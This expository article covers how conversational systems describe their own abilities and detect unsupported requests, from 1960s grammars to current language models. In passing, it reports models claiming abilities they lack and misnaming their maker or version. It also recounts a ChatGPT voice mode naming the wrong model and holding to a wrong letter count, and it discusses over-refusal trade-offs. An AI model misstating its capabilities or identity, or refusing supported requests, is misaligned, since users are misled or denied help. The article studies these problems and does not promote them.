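# What conversational AI systems can say about their own abilities, and how they guide users to wording they can interpret

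## Why a system may fail a request, and what it would need to know to say so

A conversational system is a computer program that people operate by typing or speaking ordinary sentences. Examples include database front ends of the 1970s, telephone banking lines, voice assistants and today's chatbots, which run on large language models (networks trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text). Unlike a screen of buttons, an empty text box or a microphone does not show users their options, so they ask for things the system cannot do, never ask for things it can, and use words it cannot interpret. They often ask the system what it can do, and how useful the answer is depends on whether some part of the system holds a correct record of its limits.

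Suppose someone types "Remind me tomorrow to pay the rent" into three systems. A plain chatbot has no scheduler, and nothing in it runs once the conversation stops. An older phone assistant has a scheduler, but uses it only when the request contains the words "set reminder". A newer assistant has a scheduler and interprets the sentence as typed.

The chatbot's failure is an inability, because it cannot do what the user asks, however the user words it. The phone assistant's is a wording failure, because it could do the job but does not interpret these words. The newer assistant can set the reminder and usually will. If it declines because of a policy, such as an employer's ban on personal errands on a work account, that is a refusal.

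The reply should depend on why the request failed, because the user's best next step differs in each case. If the system cannot set reminders, the reply should make clear that no reminder will come, so that the user stops rephrasing and looks elsewhere. It might also offer a line to paste into a calendar. If the system can set reminders but did not understand the wording, one short hint ("try 'set reminder'") is enough. If a rule forbids the request, the reply should say so, and preferably say whose rule it is, since somebody may be able to change it. "Sorry, I can't help with that" could follow any of these failures, so it does not tell the user what to do next.

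### Telling the failures apart

*Natural Language Interfaces to Databases* (Androutsopoulos, Ritchie and Thanisch, 1995) surveys programs that turn a typed English question into a database query. It explains that when such a program rejects a question, users often cannot tell whether it failed to understand the wording or does not cover the concept. Some keep rephrasing questions about salaries to a system that has no data on salaries, while others give up on a question that would have worked if phrased differently. A successful question can also mislead users about what else will work. Masque, one of the systems surveyed, could answer a question about countries "bordering the Baltic and bordering Sweden" but failed on "bordering the Baltic and Sweden", which users who had seen the longer version work would not expect.

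The remedy they describe is a diagnostic message that identifies the cause as an unknown word, overly complex syntax, or an unknown concept. To identify the right cause, the program has to analyze part of the sentence before it fails. Mays (1980), in *Failures in Natural Language Systems*, distinguished questions the program cannot interpret from questions it can interpret but in which the user is wrong about what the database can hold. An example of the second kind is "Which faculty take courses?" The program has a diagram of the university showing which kinds of thing can stand in which relations, and it finds no "take" relation between faculty and courses. It then varies one term of the failed relation at a time until it finds relations that do exist. Its reply adds that faculty teach courses and students take them, so the user learns what to ask instead.

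Mays also distinguished questions that fail because of the database's structure from those that fail because of its current contents. A question about who teaches a course may fail this term because nobody is teaching it, then succeed next term. A question about which courses faculty take will fail until someone redesigns the database. In the rent example, the same difference separates a system that has no scheduler from one whose scheduler is down this morning. Mays's method needs an explicit diagram, and it begins only after the program has parsed the sentence. If parsing fails, the program has nothing to check against the diagram, so it has no basis for telling users whether what they asked about exists.

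In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) sorted language models' refusals into two families. "Cannot" covers a missing channel (such as no way to produce an image), a missing skill, missing information and a faulty premise. "Should not" covers the law, privacy, indecent content and the developer's own instructions. They gave up on making the categories mutually exclusive, since a request for an obscene picture, put to a model that produces only text, belongs in both. The reason the model gives in such a case matters a good deal, because a user told "I can't make images" could take that as an invitation to ask for the same thing in prose.

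Models do not always give a reason for refusing a request. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, put 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and classified the replies that did not comply. Of these, 70% cited ethics, 6% the provider's policy and 1% inability, while 23% gave no reason. The low figure for inability means little, because the requests were chosen for being harmful. Unexplained refusals came disproportionately from older models, and 92% of GPT-4o's refusals gave no reason. Li and colleagues suggest that the reason given may affect whether users revise the request, distrust the model or just rephrase, though they did not test this on users.

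Systems may blur "can't" and "won't" because of how the underlying models process refusals. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. Each set has one prompt that is unanswerable because it concerns something fictional or unsupported, one that is unsafe, and a harmless twin of each. They recorded the model's internal activations on every prompt and subtracted each harmless twin's from its counterpart's to get a direction associated with refusing. The directions for ignorance and safety were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agree best (1 means identical and 0 unrelated). The signals that distinguish them emerge mainly in later layers. Son and colleagues conclude that the decision to refuse forms before the grounds for it. The main analysis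 used only three small models, each in two versions, and not knowing about a fictional person is related to lacking a scheduler but not the same. If the finding does carry over, a correct decision to decline is weak evidence that the stated reason is also correct.

### Habitability

A system's coverage is the set of requests, and wordings of those requests, that it can process. In *User studies and the design of Natural Language Systems* (1989), Whittaker and Stenton paired coverage with learnability, which is how easily new users find out where coverage ends. They saw no prospect of complete coverage, so users would have to learn the limits.

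Users find it hard to stay within the part of English that a system accepts, and William Watt explained why in *A Prerequisite to the Utility of Microgrammars* (1965). A microgrammar is a computer grammar that covers only part of English, and people cannot remember which part. Watt compared the user to an American archaeologist talking shop with a French colleague who knows a little English. When a simple sentence works, the American tries a similar one, and sooner or later uses one the colleague doesn't understand. The Frenchman strays less because he always knows he is using a foreign language. By the same reasoning, people should find it easier to stay within a programming language than within a fragment of their native language. Watt thought this highly plausible but said he knew of no experiment on it.

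Watt's solution was to build in the wordings that users were likely to extrapolate from those the system already accepted. A grammar that accepts "Is a neuron here?" should also accept "Is there a neuron here?", "Are there any neurons here?" and the same questions about astrocytes. In 1968 he defined a habitable language as one whose users can express themselves "without straying over the language's boundaries into unallowed sentences". *Designing habitable dialogues for speech-based interaction with computers* (Hone and Baber, 2001) starts from this definition. A minimally habitable system accepts one sentence for each meaning a user might want to express. A fully habitable one accepts every paraphrase, but Watt argued that real systems can only approximate this because the paraphrases multiply. With four openings for the rent request ("remind me", "don't let me forget" and so on), three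 ways of placing the day and five ways of describing the payment, there are 60 sentences with one meaning. Adding a choice of three polite phrases, or none, brings the total to 240.

Single words cause the same trouble. Hone and Baber cite 1987 work by Furnas and colleagues, who found that people's spontaneous word choices vary so much that a system with one name for each function would fail 80 to 90% of the time. In a study by Whittaker and Stenton, twelve people typed questions about a database of paintings while a hidden human answered them, so that no program's limits shaped their English. When the experimenters fed the 384 sentences to a prototype language system, the most common failure by far was an unknown word, which occurred 401 times. About 45% of these cases involved words that people needed for the task itself, such as "arrange", "previous" and "another". Many of the gaps would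 have been trivial to fill, but only once someone knew about them.

### Five levels of constraint

Hone and Baber divided the limits on what a user may say into five levels, from broadest to narrowest. The banking examples below are theirs, and the last column applies each level to the rent example.

| Level | What it restricts | In a banking system | For the rent reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | The services that exist | Balances and transfers, but no pizza orders | There is no scheduler |
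| Dialogue | What counts as meaningful at this point in the exchange | After a question about when to make a transfer, only a time | After "What time?", the answer "make it Friday instead" fails |
| Syntactic | The order of words and the sentences allowed | "Current account balance" works, "my balance please" does not | "Set reminder rent" works, "rent, set reminder" does not |
| Lexical | Individual words | "Balance", "total" and "sum", but not "reckoning" | "Reminder" works, "nudge" does not |
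| Recognition | The manner of speaking | Accent, speed, pauses and background noise | The system takes "rent" for "tent" |

If a system cannot do what the user asks, the failure is at the semantic level. Wording failures, in the strict sense, occur at the syntactic and lexical levels. A spoken request can also fail even when the words are right. The scheme has no level for requests the system refuses.

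Relaxing a system's constraints at one level can tighten them at another. A speech system that accepts "oh", "zero" and "nought" for the digit 0 suits more speakers, but its recognition gets worse because "oh" and "nought" are easily confused with other digits. Hone and Baber also describe a 1996 study by Murray, Jones and Frankish in which a strict word order improved recognition but lowered overall performance, because users kept breaking the order. Overall performance was best with a partly flexible order.

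*Revisiting Habitability in Conversational Systems* (Kocaballi, Coiera and Berkovsky, 2020) uses the five levels to distinguish two things a user may be unable to see. One is what the system can do, which is the semantic level, and the other is what language it accepts, which covers the other four. A system that can identify which level failed can suggest another term for an unknown word, a rephrasing for a syntactic failure, and slower or louder speech for a recognition failure.

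### What language models changed

A language model has no list of allowed sentences. "nudge me re rent tmrw pls" works as well as the textbook version, and most of what Watt worried about is no longer a problem. The remaining limits come from the model and the deployment. The model is the trained network, with its knowledge and skill. The deployment is everything around the model that determines what it can do: the operator's instructions, the tools it can call, its memory, and when it runs. The same model could be used in all three systems in the rent example. Whether a system has a scheduler depends on the deployment, so training cannot settle it.

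When a grammar rejected a sentence, the user at least learned of the limit immediately. A chatbot without a scheduler can interpret the rent request correctly and still promise something it can't do, and the user can't see that the scheduler is missing (a later section covers this failure). *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) reports cases in which a model claimed capabilities it lacked, and suggests that users may correct their own misconceptions about its limits when they can see it fail. It argues for communicating capabilities outside the chat. That seems right for the rent request, because the user discovers the failure only when the landlord writes about the rent.

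Wording still matters. People who program in plain English may have to learn the subset of natural language that produces good results, according to *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026). One participant called this "learning to play by [the model's] rules". *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a related difficulty, the "gulf of envisioning", which is the gap between what people intend to do with a model and the prompts they write. Poor wording once produced an error message, but now it produces a worse answer, and the user may not suspect that the wording is the cause.

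Some designers still deliberately limit a system to a fixed set of questions. *Never the Number* (2026) describes a database system, GROUNDER, that answers only questions matching a pool of templates and refuses the rest. It includes a language model, but the correctness of its answers doesn't depend on that model. Limiting the questions makes the system more reliable. It also makes it easy for the system to say correctly that it can't answer a question, because it can check the question against the pool.

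### Overconfidence and discrimination

No such check exists for a skill. Nothing in the deployment records whether a model will manage to fix a given bug, so the model can at best estimate the probability that it will. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, call an estimate made before attempting the task "in-advance confidence". They judge such estimates by two measures, which are easy to confuse.

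Overconfidence is the average predicted success rate minus the actual success rate. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. It is usually called AUROC ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"), and random guessing scores 0.5.

If a model solves six of ten tasks but predicts a 0.9 chance of success on each, its overconfidence is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.30. Its predictions are tied in all 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a success and a failure, so its AUROC is 0.5. If it instead predicts 0.95 for the six tasks it will solve and 0.85 for the four it will not, its average prediction is 0.91 and its overconfidence rises slightly to 0.31. But the success now has the higher prediction in all 24 pairs, so the AUROC is a perfect 1.0.

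If the model is told to decline any task with a prediction below 0.5, it will attempt all ten with either set of predictions and fail four. With the 0.95 and 0.85 predictions, an operator who has looked at past results can raise the cutoff to 0.9, and the model will then decline exactly the four tasks it would have failed. No cutoff does that for a model that always predicts 0.9. Subtracting 0.3 from each of its predictions would eliminate its overconfidence but still wouldn't show which tasks to decline. A user who sees only "85% likely to succeed" beside a task that is going to fail has been misinformed, even if the model ranked that task correctly.

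## Where a system's description of itself comes from

Someone deciding whether to rely on a system for a reminder to pay the rent may first ask, "Can you set reminders?" This is a capability question, a question about what the system itself can do, knows or has access to. The answer may come from text that a person wrote for the purpose, from a stored description of the system's contents, from training, or from instructions given to the model when it runs. These sources go out of date at different rates, and none covers everything a user might ask.

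### Help text and stored descriptions

The simplest method is for a person to write a paragraph that the program prints when someone types "help". The author can include anything known at the time, such as the functions, some sample wordings and the price. But the paragraph covers only the questions its author foresaw, and the program never checks it against what it can currently do. Such text can quickly become wrong. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a running list of changes to its models, records that on May 28, 2026 the company removed canvas, a writing and coding feature, from GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.5 Thinking, though paying users could still reach it for a while through older models. Any help page that recommended canvas then became wrong for users of the two newer models.

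A program can instead compose its answer from a description of its own contents. *The TEXT System for Natural Language Generation* (McKeown, 1982) describes a program that does this for questions about what a database contains. McKeown cites experiments from the 1970s in which people often asked about a database's structure before they asked for anything in it. TEXT answers three kinds of question: what something is, what the database holds on it, and how two things differ. She tested it on part of a US Office of Naval Research database of vehicles and weapons.

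TEXT's stored description arranges the kinds of thing in the database in a hierarchy. Ships and submarines come under water-going vehicles, which come under vehicles, and each kind has a list of its data fields. To answer a question, TEXT first selects the part of the hierarchy around the thing asked about. It then picks an outline from a set that McKeown derived by studying how people write explanations. Few facts hold for every member of a kind high in the hierarchy, so for a guided projectile TEXT picks an outline that describes the subtypes, torpedoes and missiles. For a ship, which is lower down, it gives a definition, some data fields and an example. It fills the outline with facts from the selected part, preferring those that connect best with the previous sentence, and a grammar turns the result into English. When asked "What kind of data do you have?", it replied that there were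 "2 types of entities in the ONR database: destructive devices and vehicles", and went on to the kinds of information stored about each.

TEXT takes every fact in its answer from the description, so it will not report having data on salaries unless the description is wrong. McCoy, in *Augmenting a Database Knowledge Representation for Natural Language Generation* (1982), called coding this description by hand "a long and tedious process" and an obstacle to moving TEXT to other databases. Her program, ENHANCE, derives the lower levels of the hierarchy from the records, but people must still code the upper levels by hand. For example, it finds that ocean escorts carry between 2 and 22 torpedoes. ENHANCE works better when a person gives it hints, such as that hull numbers beginning with "CV" belong to aircraft carriers, or that a ship's class matters more than its fuel capacity. Without them,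 it may sort ships into groups that sailors would not recognize.

TEXT describes the data in a database but not the language for querying it. The program could not interpret English questions, so users had to enter them in a notation such as "(definition SHIP)". Someone who learned from TEXT that the database held ocean escorts would still not know which English sentences would retrieve them. In Hone and Baber's scheme, TEXT describes only the semantic level.

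### What a model's weights can hold

A language model has no description of itself unless somebody supplies one. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine what text it produces. The weights stop changing when training ends, so they cannot reflect later decisions. The developer may not choose the product's name, price and features until late, and may then revise them. Another company that builds on the model will make its own choices. A model may still give the right answer by luck, or because the developer made the decision early enough to train on it, but it will go on giving that answer after the decision changes.

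Two products can also share a model but differ in what they can do. When OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025, it described the product as using the same underlying model as o3. Users could generate images with o3 but not with o3-pro, so any single answer to "Can you make images?" learned in training would have been wrong for one of them. The model can even change during a conversation. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued on newer models, so any earlier reply that correctly named the model would have been out of date.

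Much of the information about AI systems in a model's weights comes from text about earlier systems. Most text about a model is written after its release, too late to be included in its training text. A new model has learned from many pages about its predecessors and competitors, but few or none about itself. Unless the model is given other information about its abilities, the most likely continuation of "As an AI assistant, I can..." describes an assistant from a year or more ago. If that assistant had no web search, the new model may say that it has none either, even when a search tool is connected. Training text also includes replies written by other AI systems, and a model that learns from one system's replies may give that system's name as its own.

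Developers can counter this by training a model on how to describe itself. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues set out the character and conduct that Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and write that the document plays a crucial role in training. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Anthropic uses it to create synthetic training data (text produced by a model). Such training suits facts that are the same in every deployment, such as who made the model, but not facts that vary, such as whether a scheduler is present.

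Askell and colleagues attribute most foreseeable failures of AI models to bad values, a lack of wisdom, or limited knowledge of "themselves, the world, or the context in which they're being deployed". Anthropic can issue separate guidelines, including some on connecting tools, that often contain knowledge Claude lacks by default. Askell and colleagues also warn that training on a narrow behavior often has broad effects on the model's understanding of who it is. A model trained to always recommend professional help, for instance, might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the user. That example concerns character, but training a model to deny one ability could plausibly make it deny others too.

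Once a developer publishes a description of its model, that description becomes training text for later models. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, argues that there is no clean way to filter the constitution and discussion of it out of future training data. Later versions of Claude will therefore learn about superseded versions of the constitution, and other companies' models will learn about Claude from it. No one has shown that a model can fill the gaps in such a description by inspecting itself. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) found no evidence that current models have complete access to a description of themselves. A later section covers what they can report.

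### Errors about maker, version and cutoff

Asking a model who made it is a convenient test because the correct answer is known. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models (26.8%) claimed a developer other than their own. Five named OpenAI, four DeepSeek and four Anthropic, and some named more than one company. Models from the Allen Institute for AI, Arcee and StepFun were among those that named OpenAI. *Just Ask* attributes the errors to the dominance of training data from prominent laboratories in the text used for fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples. This explanation fits most of the errors, but Baidu's ERNIE named "OpenCore AI" as its developer, which is hard to trace to text about a famous laboratory.

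The 26.8% figure is probably higher than ordinary users would encounter, because the prompts were designed to extract hidden instructions. *STEMMA* (2026) also used adversarial prompts, written to make models misstate their identity. The models that gave the wrong maker mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Both results are better evidence of which names models give when they misidentify themselves than of how often they do so.

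Models seem to identify their family more reliably than their version. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested whether four reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, could identify themselves: OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They gave the right family in 314 of 320 trials. In the other six, they misidentified themselves four times, including once when o4-mini called itself Claude Instant, and refused to answer twice. None ever gave its exact model name. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which do not reason before answering, were much less reliable at identifying themselves.

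One would expect this pattern if self-description comes from training. A developer can train repeatedly on a family name because it lasts for years, but the version name changes with each release, and the training text contains many earlier version names. The experiment did not test that explanation, and its models are now old. OpenAI retired GPT-4o and o4-mini from ChatGPT in February 2026 and scheduled o3 to follow in August.

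A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training text ends. The weights contain no label with this date, so unless the developer supplies it, the model has to infer it from what it knows about recent months. People keep writing about a month for years afterward, so the training text covers the last months before the cutoff thinly. A model that judges by the amount of material will therefore tend to place its cutoff too early, though this argument doesn't show by how much.

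A wrong cutoff matters when the model has to decide whether its information is still current. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, lists outdated information among the reasons for a model to express uncertainty (OpenAI, 2025). In one example, a user asks about the population of Paraguay. In the approved reply, the model searches the web and gives an estimate with its date. Presenting the 2022 census figure as the current population breaks the rule, because that figure is probably out of date.

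### Instructions and tool lists

The developer can also put the facts into the text that the model receives at the start of a conversation. For tools, OpenAI describes a message from the company or the application's developer that lists the available tools, what each does and the syntax for using it. To use a tool, the model writes a message addressed to it. The application runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there. A model that receives "Can you set reminders?" can check the list for a scheduler. The list does for a chatbot roughly what the stored hierarchy does for TEXT, and the developer can change it at any time without retraining the model.

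A system's description of itself is only as good as the instructions the developer gives it. If an app has a reminders button that the developer left out of those instructions, the model may say "I can't set reminders," which is true of the model but misleads the user about the app. A tool listed in the instructions may also be out of service, and the list does not show how well the model will use each tool.

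Some facts about a deployment never reach the model. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the application keeps only the newest and most relevant parts, and OpenAI notes that the user may not know which parts the model still receives. A model running inside another company's application cannot determine whether there is an end user other than the developer, or what that user sees.

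A system's instructions may need to state its limits as explicitly as its tools, since the lack of a tool such as a scheduler is easy to overlook. An unofficial copy of the instructions for *GPT-5.2 Thinking*, posted online, lists a knowledge cutoff of August 2025. It also tells the model that it is "incapable of performing work asynchronously or in the background" and must never ask the user to wait. If the copy is accurate, OpenAI was giving the model two facts that it could not be relied on to know from training. The sentence about background work should keep the model from making promises such as "I'll remind you tomorrow". A later section reports tests of whether telling a model such facts works.

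### The voice that named the wrong model

In September 2026 a widely shared video showed ChatGPT's voice mode misidentifying itself. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes how a content creator called Husk asked it how many times the letter "e" occurs in "seventeen". It answered three, although there are four, and stuck to that answer after spelling out the word. It also said that its underlying model was GPT-6 and that this was "pretty much" the smartest model available.

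An OpenAI employee replied to Husk that voice mode was still running on an older model, GPT-Live-1. *OpenAI launches GPT-Live voice model series ahead of broad GPT-5.6 release* (Deutscher, 2026) had reported the July launch of the series to which that model belongs. The model can listen and speak at the same time. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, published three days before the video, it can also hand deeper reasoning and actions to the models and tools it is paired with. The employee said no such handover had occurred in the video. Husk asked why the system had not delegated once the user pushed back, and the employee called this a "good point".

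The name "GPT-6" is unlikely to have come from old training text, because it refers to something newer than the voice model. It could have come from the deployment's instructions, an earlier remark by the user, or somewhere else, and the employee's reply did not show which.

Even a correct name would have been only part of the answer Husk needed. In a system that delegates, the answer to "Which model are you?" can change from one reply to the next. A useful answer would have been that GPT-Live-1 was speaking and could consult a stronger model, but had not done so for this question. Only the deployment has a record of whether the stronger model was consulted, so the model can report this only if the deployment passes it that record. OpenAI had already faced a version of this problem in text chats in October 2025, when it was routing some sensitive messages to a different model. It wrote then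 that ChatGPT would "continue to tell users which model is active when asked".

### What developers tell models to say

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI instructs its models to be forthright about their "knowledge, confidence, capabilities, and actions", especially when a reasonable user might find the facts surprising or consequential. If a model cannot carry out an instruction, it should say so and attempt the rest. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

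The examples in the 2025 version show that OpenAI does not want a model to say too readily that it can't do something. A model breaks the rules if it replies that a competition math problem is too hard, but commits only a minor fault if it tries, fails and admits the failure. If asked for the MD5 hash (a fixed-length code calculated from a piece of text) of a word whose hash it has not memorized, however, the model should say that it is unsure and recommend a dedicated tool. If a user holds a page up to the camera and glare hides the text, "I can't see what you're showing me" is a violation, because the user could fix the problem by moving the page. The model should mention the glare and ask the user to adjust the page or read it aloud.

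A model should also be honest about the limits its instructions set, unless those instructions are confidential. If a developer forbids the word "delve" without marking the rule as secret, and a user asks whether the model is allowed to use it, the model should say no. Declining to answer counts as over-refusal, and claiming it can use the word counts as a lie. If the company's own instruction is explicitly confidential, the model should decline to answer, and in some cases may lie to protect it.

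Developers may also instruct a model to conceal its identity. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company has built a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and does not want users to know. When a user asks whether GPT-4 powers it, the approved reply is "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." Users cannot tell whether the bot says "I'm not sure" because it lacks the information or because a developer told it to say so. OpenAI adds that using a model's output to mislead people may still violate its usage policies.

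Anthropic's constitution also allows Claude to play another AI. Even in that role, according to a passage that thezvi quotes, Claude must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. The rule doesn't assure users which AI they are talking to.

OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not fully follow the Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured compliance using 596 short test conversations that cover every part of the document dealing with text. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These scores cover the whole document, and self-description is only a small part of it. The automated grader was GPT-5 Thinking, which also scored highest. The tests used simple everyday requests and left out agentic settings, where a model acts through tools and can make the most mistakes about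 its own abilities.

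## Recognising an unsupported request when the functions are a fixed list

People sometimes ask a system to do something without first asking whether it can. Someone might type "Pay my rent tomorrow" into an assistant that can only set reminders, alarms and timers. The assistant has to detect from that sentence that the request is out of scope, meaning that it matches none of the supported functions. If it doesn't, it will probably set a reminder, and the user may believe that the rent will be paid. Developers cannot list every out-of-scope request, even when the supported functions are a fixed list.

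### Failure to parse

In a system built on a grammar, the parser does the detecting. The developer writes the grammar so that every sentence it accepts corresponds to a function, and the system rejects everything else. "Pay my rent tomorrow" fails because no rule covers "pay". A supported request in a wording that the developer did not foresee fails in the same way. (A later section covers Targeted Help, which runs a second recognizer on rejected speech to find out what the user said.)

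GROUNDER, the template-based database system from the first section, is a modern version of this approach. *Never the Number* calls the approach "structural abstention", meaning that the system can refuse a request without estimating its own confidence. The idea goes back at least to 2003, when Popescu and colleagues defined a class of questions that a database interface could answer with guaranteed correctness, and had it refuse all others. In GROUNDER, a language model uses the user's words to fill in a form with entries such as the product, the store and the week. Ordinary code then checks the form. If entries conflict, the system tells the user, and if something is missing, it asks for it. If the form matches a question template, the system restates the question in plain words and waits for the user to agree before computing anything. If no template matches, it suggests the nearest questions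 it can answer.

The language model can still misread an unsupported question as a supported one, for example by entering revenue when the user asked about profit. The user can then notice the error only by reading the restated question.

### Intent classifiers that can reject

Most commercial chatbots of the past decade used an intent classifier instead of a grammar. *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) describes how these systems work. The classifier assigns each message to one of a fixed list of intents, and the system extracts the details it needs. "I need a taxi to the station" becomes the intent "book taxi" with the destination "station". The developer supplies example sentences for each intent, and the classifier learns from them to recognise other wordings.

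However, a basic classifier always returns one of its intents, whatever the user typed. If it has three intents, it outputs three probabilities that add up to 1. The simplest way to let it reject a request is to set a confidence threshold. If the highest probability is below the threshold, the system treats the request as out of scope. The table applies a threshold of 0.7 to invented probabilities for the reminder assistant.

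| Request | Reminder | Alarm | Timer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Remind me to pay the rent" | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Accepts, correctly |
| "Order me a pizza" | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.27 | Rejects, correctly |
| "Buzz me at 9 about the rent" | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.04 | Rejects, wrongly |
| "Pay my rent tomorrow" | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.04 | Accepts, wrongly |

The mistakes arise because the probabilities only compare the known intents with one another. The 0.88 correctly indicates that the sentence looks much more like a reminder than like an alarm or a timer. When the highest probability is low, the reason may only be that two functions both fit. Bocklisch and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who writes "I lost my wallet", which could call for several different tasks. The system should ask which one the customer wants rather than say, falsely, that it can't help.

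A system that can't handle a request can pass it to a person instead of just apologising. *Calendar.help* (Cranshaw, Elwany and colleagues, 2017) describes an email assistant for scheduling meetings, built at Microsoft, that passed a step to a human worker when its automatic component had low confidence. If the worker couldn't complete the step either, they could click "I can't answer", which sent the case to a scheduling expert.

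An alternative to a threshold is to train a "none of these" class on examples of out-of-scope requests. A variant uses two classifiers, one to decide whether the request is in scope and another to pick the intent. Both approaches can learn the boundary between in-scope and out-of-scope requests directly, but only from the out-of-scope examples collected for training.

### The CLINC150 benchmark

Before 2019, most public datasets for intent classification contained no out-of-scope requests, so a classifier could score well on them without being able to reject anything. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced the dataset now known as CLINC150 to fill this gap. It has 150 intents in 10 domains, such as banking, travel and cooking, each with 150 requests (100 for training, 20 for validation and 30 for testing).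 It also has 1,200 out-of-scope requests, 1,000 of them for testing.

Crowd workers wrote the requests. Some of the out-of-scope ones were failed attempts to write a request for a given intent. For the others, workers responded to prompts on topics outside the 150 intents. Only about 69% of what they wrote from these prompts was out of scope, so experts had to check each request against the whole list. The out-of-scope requests include "how are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom", which an ordinary user might well ask an assistant.

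The most accurate classifier was BERT, a neural network that first learns to fill in missing words in text. The table gives its accuracy on supported requests and its recall, the share of out-of-scope requests it identified.

| How BERT rejects | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Extra class, 100 out-of-scope training examples | 96.9% | 40.3% |
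| Extra class, 250 examples | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Two classifiers, 250 examples | 94.4% | 46.5% |

With the threshold, BERT treated 477 of the 1,000 out-of-scope test requests as requests for one of its 150 functions. Rasa's software had the highest recall of any system, 66%, when trained with an extra class and 250 out-of-scope examples. More out-of-scope examples helped every system that used an extra class, but Larson and colleagues note that they are expensive to collect. Thresholds don't require these examples for training, but some gave erratic results. Rasa's recall with a threshold fell from 31% to 1% when the experimenters halved the in-scope training data.

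### What a flag is worth

Larson and colleagues reported recall but not precision, the share of a detector's flags that are correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests are out of scope, and the detector catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 80 + (0.05 × 900) = 125 requests, 80 of them correctly, so its precision is 64%. The detector misses 20 unsupported requests, and the system wrongly tells 45 users that it can't do what they asked.

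With a stricter cutoff, the detector might catch 90% of unsupported requests and wrongly flag 15% of supported ones. It would raise 90 + 135 = 225 flags, with a precision of 40%. Compared with the first setting, it would prevent 10 misses but add 90 over-refusals, so it is better only if a miss does more than nine times as much harm as an over-refusal. Larson and colleagues considered misses worse, because the user gets a completely wrong response, whereas a false flag only prompts the user to try again. That argument is convincing for an assistant that moves money, but less so for one whose mistakes are obvious and harmless, especially since a user who wrongly hears "I can't do that" may never try again.

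Precision also depends on how common out-of-scope requests are. If only 20 of the 1,000 are out of scope, the original detector catches 16 of them and wrongly flags 49 other requests, so its precision falls to 25%. Out-of-scope requests make up 18% of the CLINC150 test set, so a detector may be much less precise in a product whose users mostly know what it does.

### Newer detectors

A language model can replace the classifier. In *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025), the prompt lists the intents and defines an out-of-scope label, and the model returns either an intent or that label in a single step.

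Other designs use a language model only when the classifier is unsure. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1-8B the request and the classifier's three likeliest intents, and had it pick one or declare the request out of scope. To fine-tune it without real out-of-scope requests, they paired each supported request with three wrong intents and set "out of scope" as the right answer. They tested it on user requests to their company's deployed system, which has 42 intents. When the language model handled every request, fine-tuning raised its recall from 40% to 70%, but precision stayed at about 51%, so nearly half of its out-of-scope flags were still wrong.

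The same trade-off appears in their results on Powerplay11, a set of messages to an online gaming company's chatbot. About 68% of the messages are out of scope. An earlier method caught 95% of these but correctly identified only 41% of the supported messages. Zaera and colleagues' method caught 75% of the out-of-scope messages and correctly identified 56% of the supported ones.

*A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method* (Xu, Kang and Lü, 2026) replaces the probability threshold with a measure of distance. A small language model turns each sentence into a point in a 384-dimensional space, where sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The program groups the training sentences for each intent into two clusters and draws a boundary around each cluster, based on the average distance of its sentences from the center and how much that distance varies. It rejects any request that falls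 outside every boundary.

They tested this partly on Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions covering 77 intents, by hiding some intents during training and treating them as out of scope. With a quarter of the intents hidden, the method had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 86% at detecting them, against 46% for a probability threshold. A detector that flagged everything would score about 40%, so the threshold was barely useful. But the new system was worse at telling the supported intents apart, with an average F1 of 70% against 85%. These figures are not comparable with the 2019 recall figures, because the 2019 test used requests that people wrote to fall outside the list rather than hidden intents.

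### Near misses

Some unsupported requests are much harder to detect than others. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) divide them into unsupported domains, unsupported actions within a supported domain, and unsupported parameters of a supported action. For the reminder assistant, a question about back pain falls outside the domain. "Share my reminders with my landlord" requires an action the assistant lacks. "Remind me when I walk past the bank" requires an action it has, setting a reminder, but it can't use a place as the trigger.

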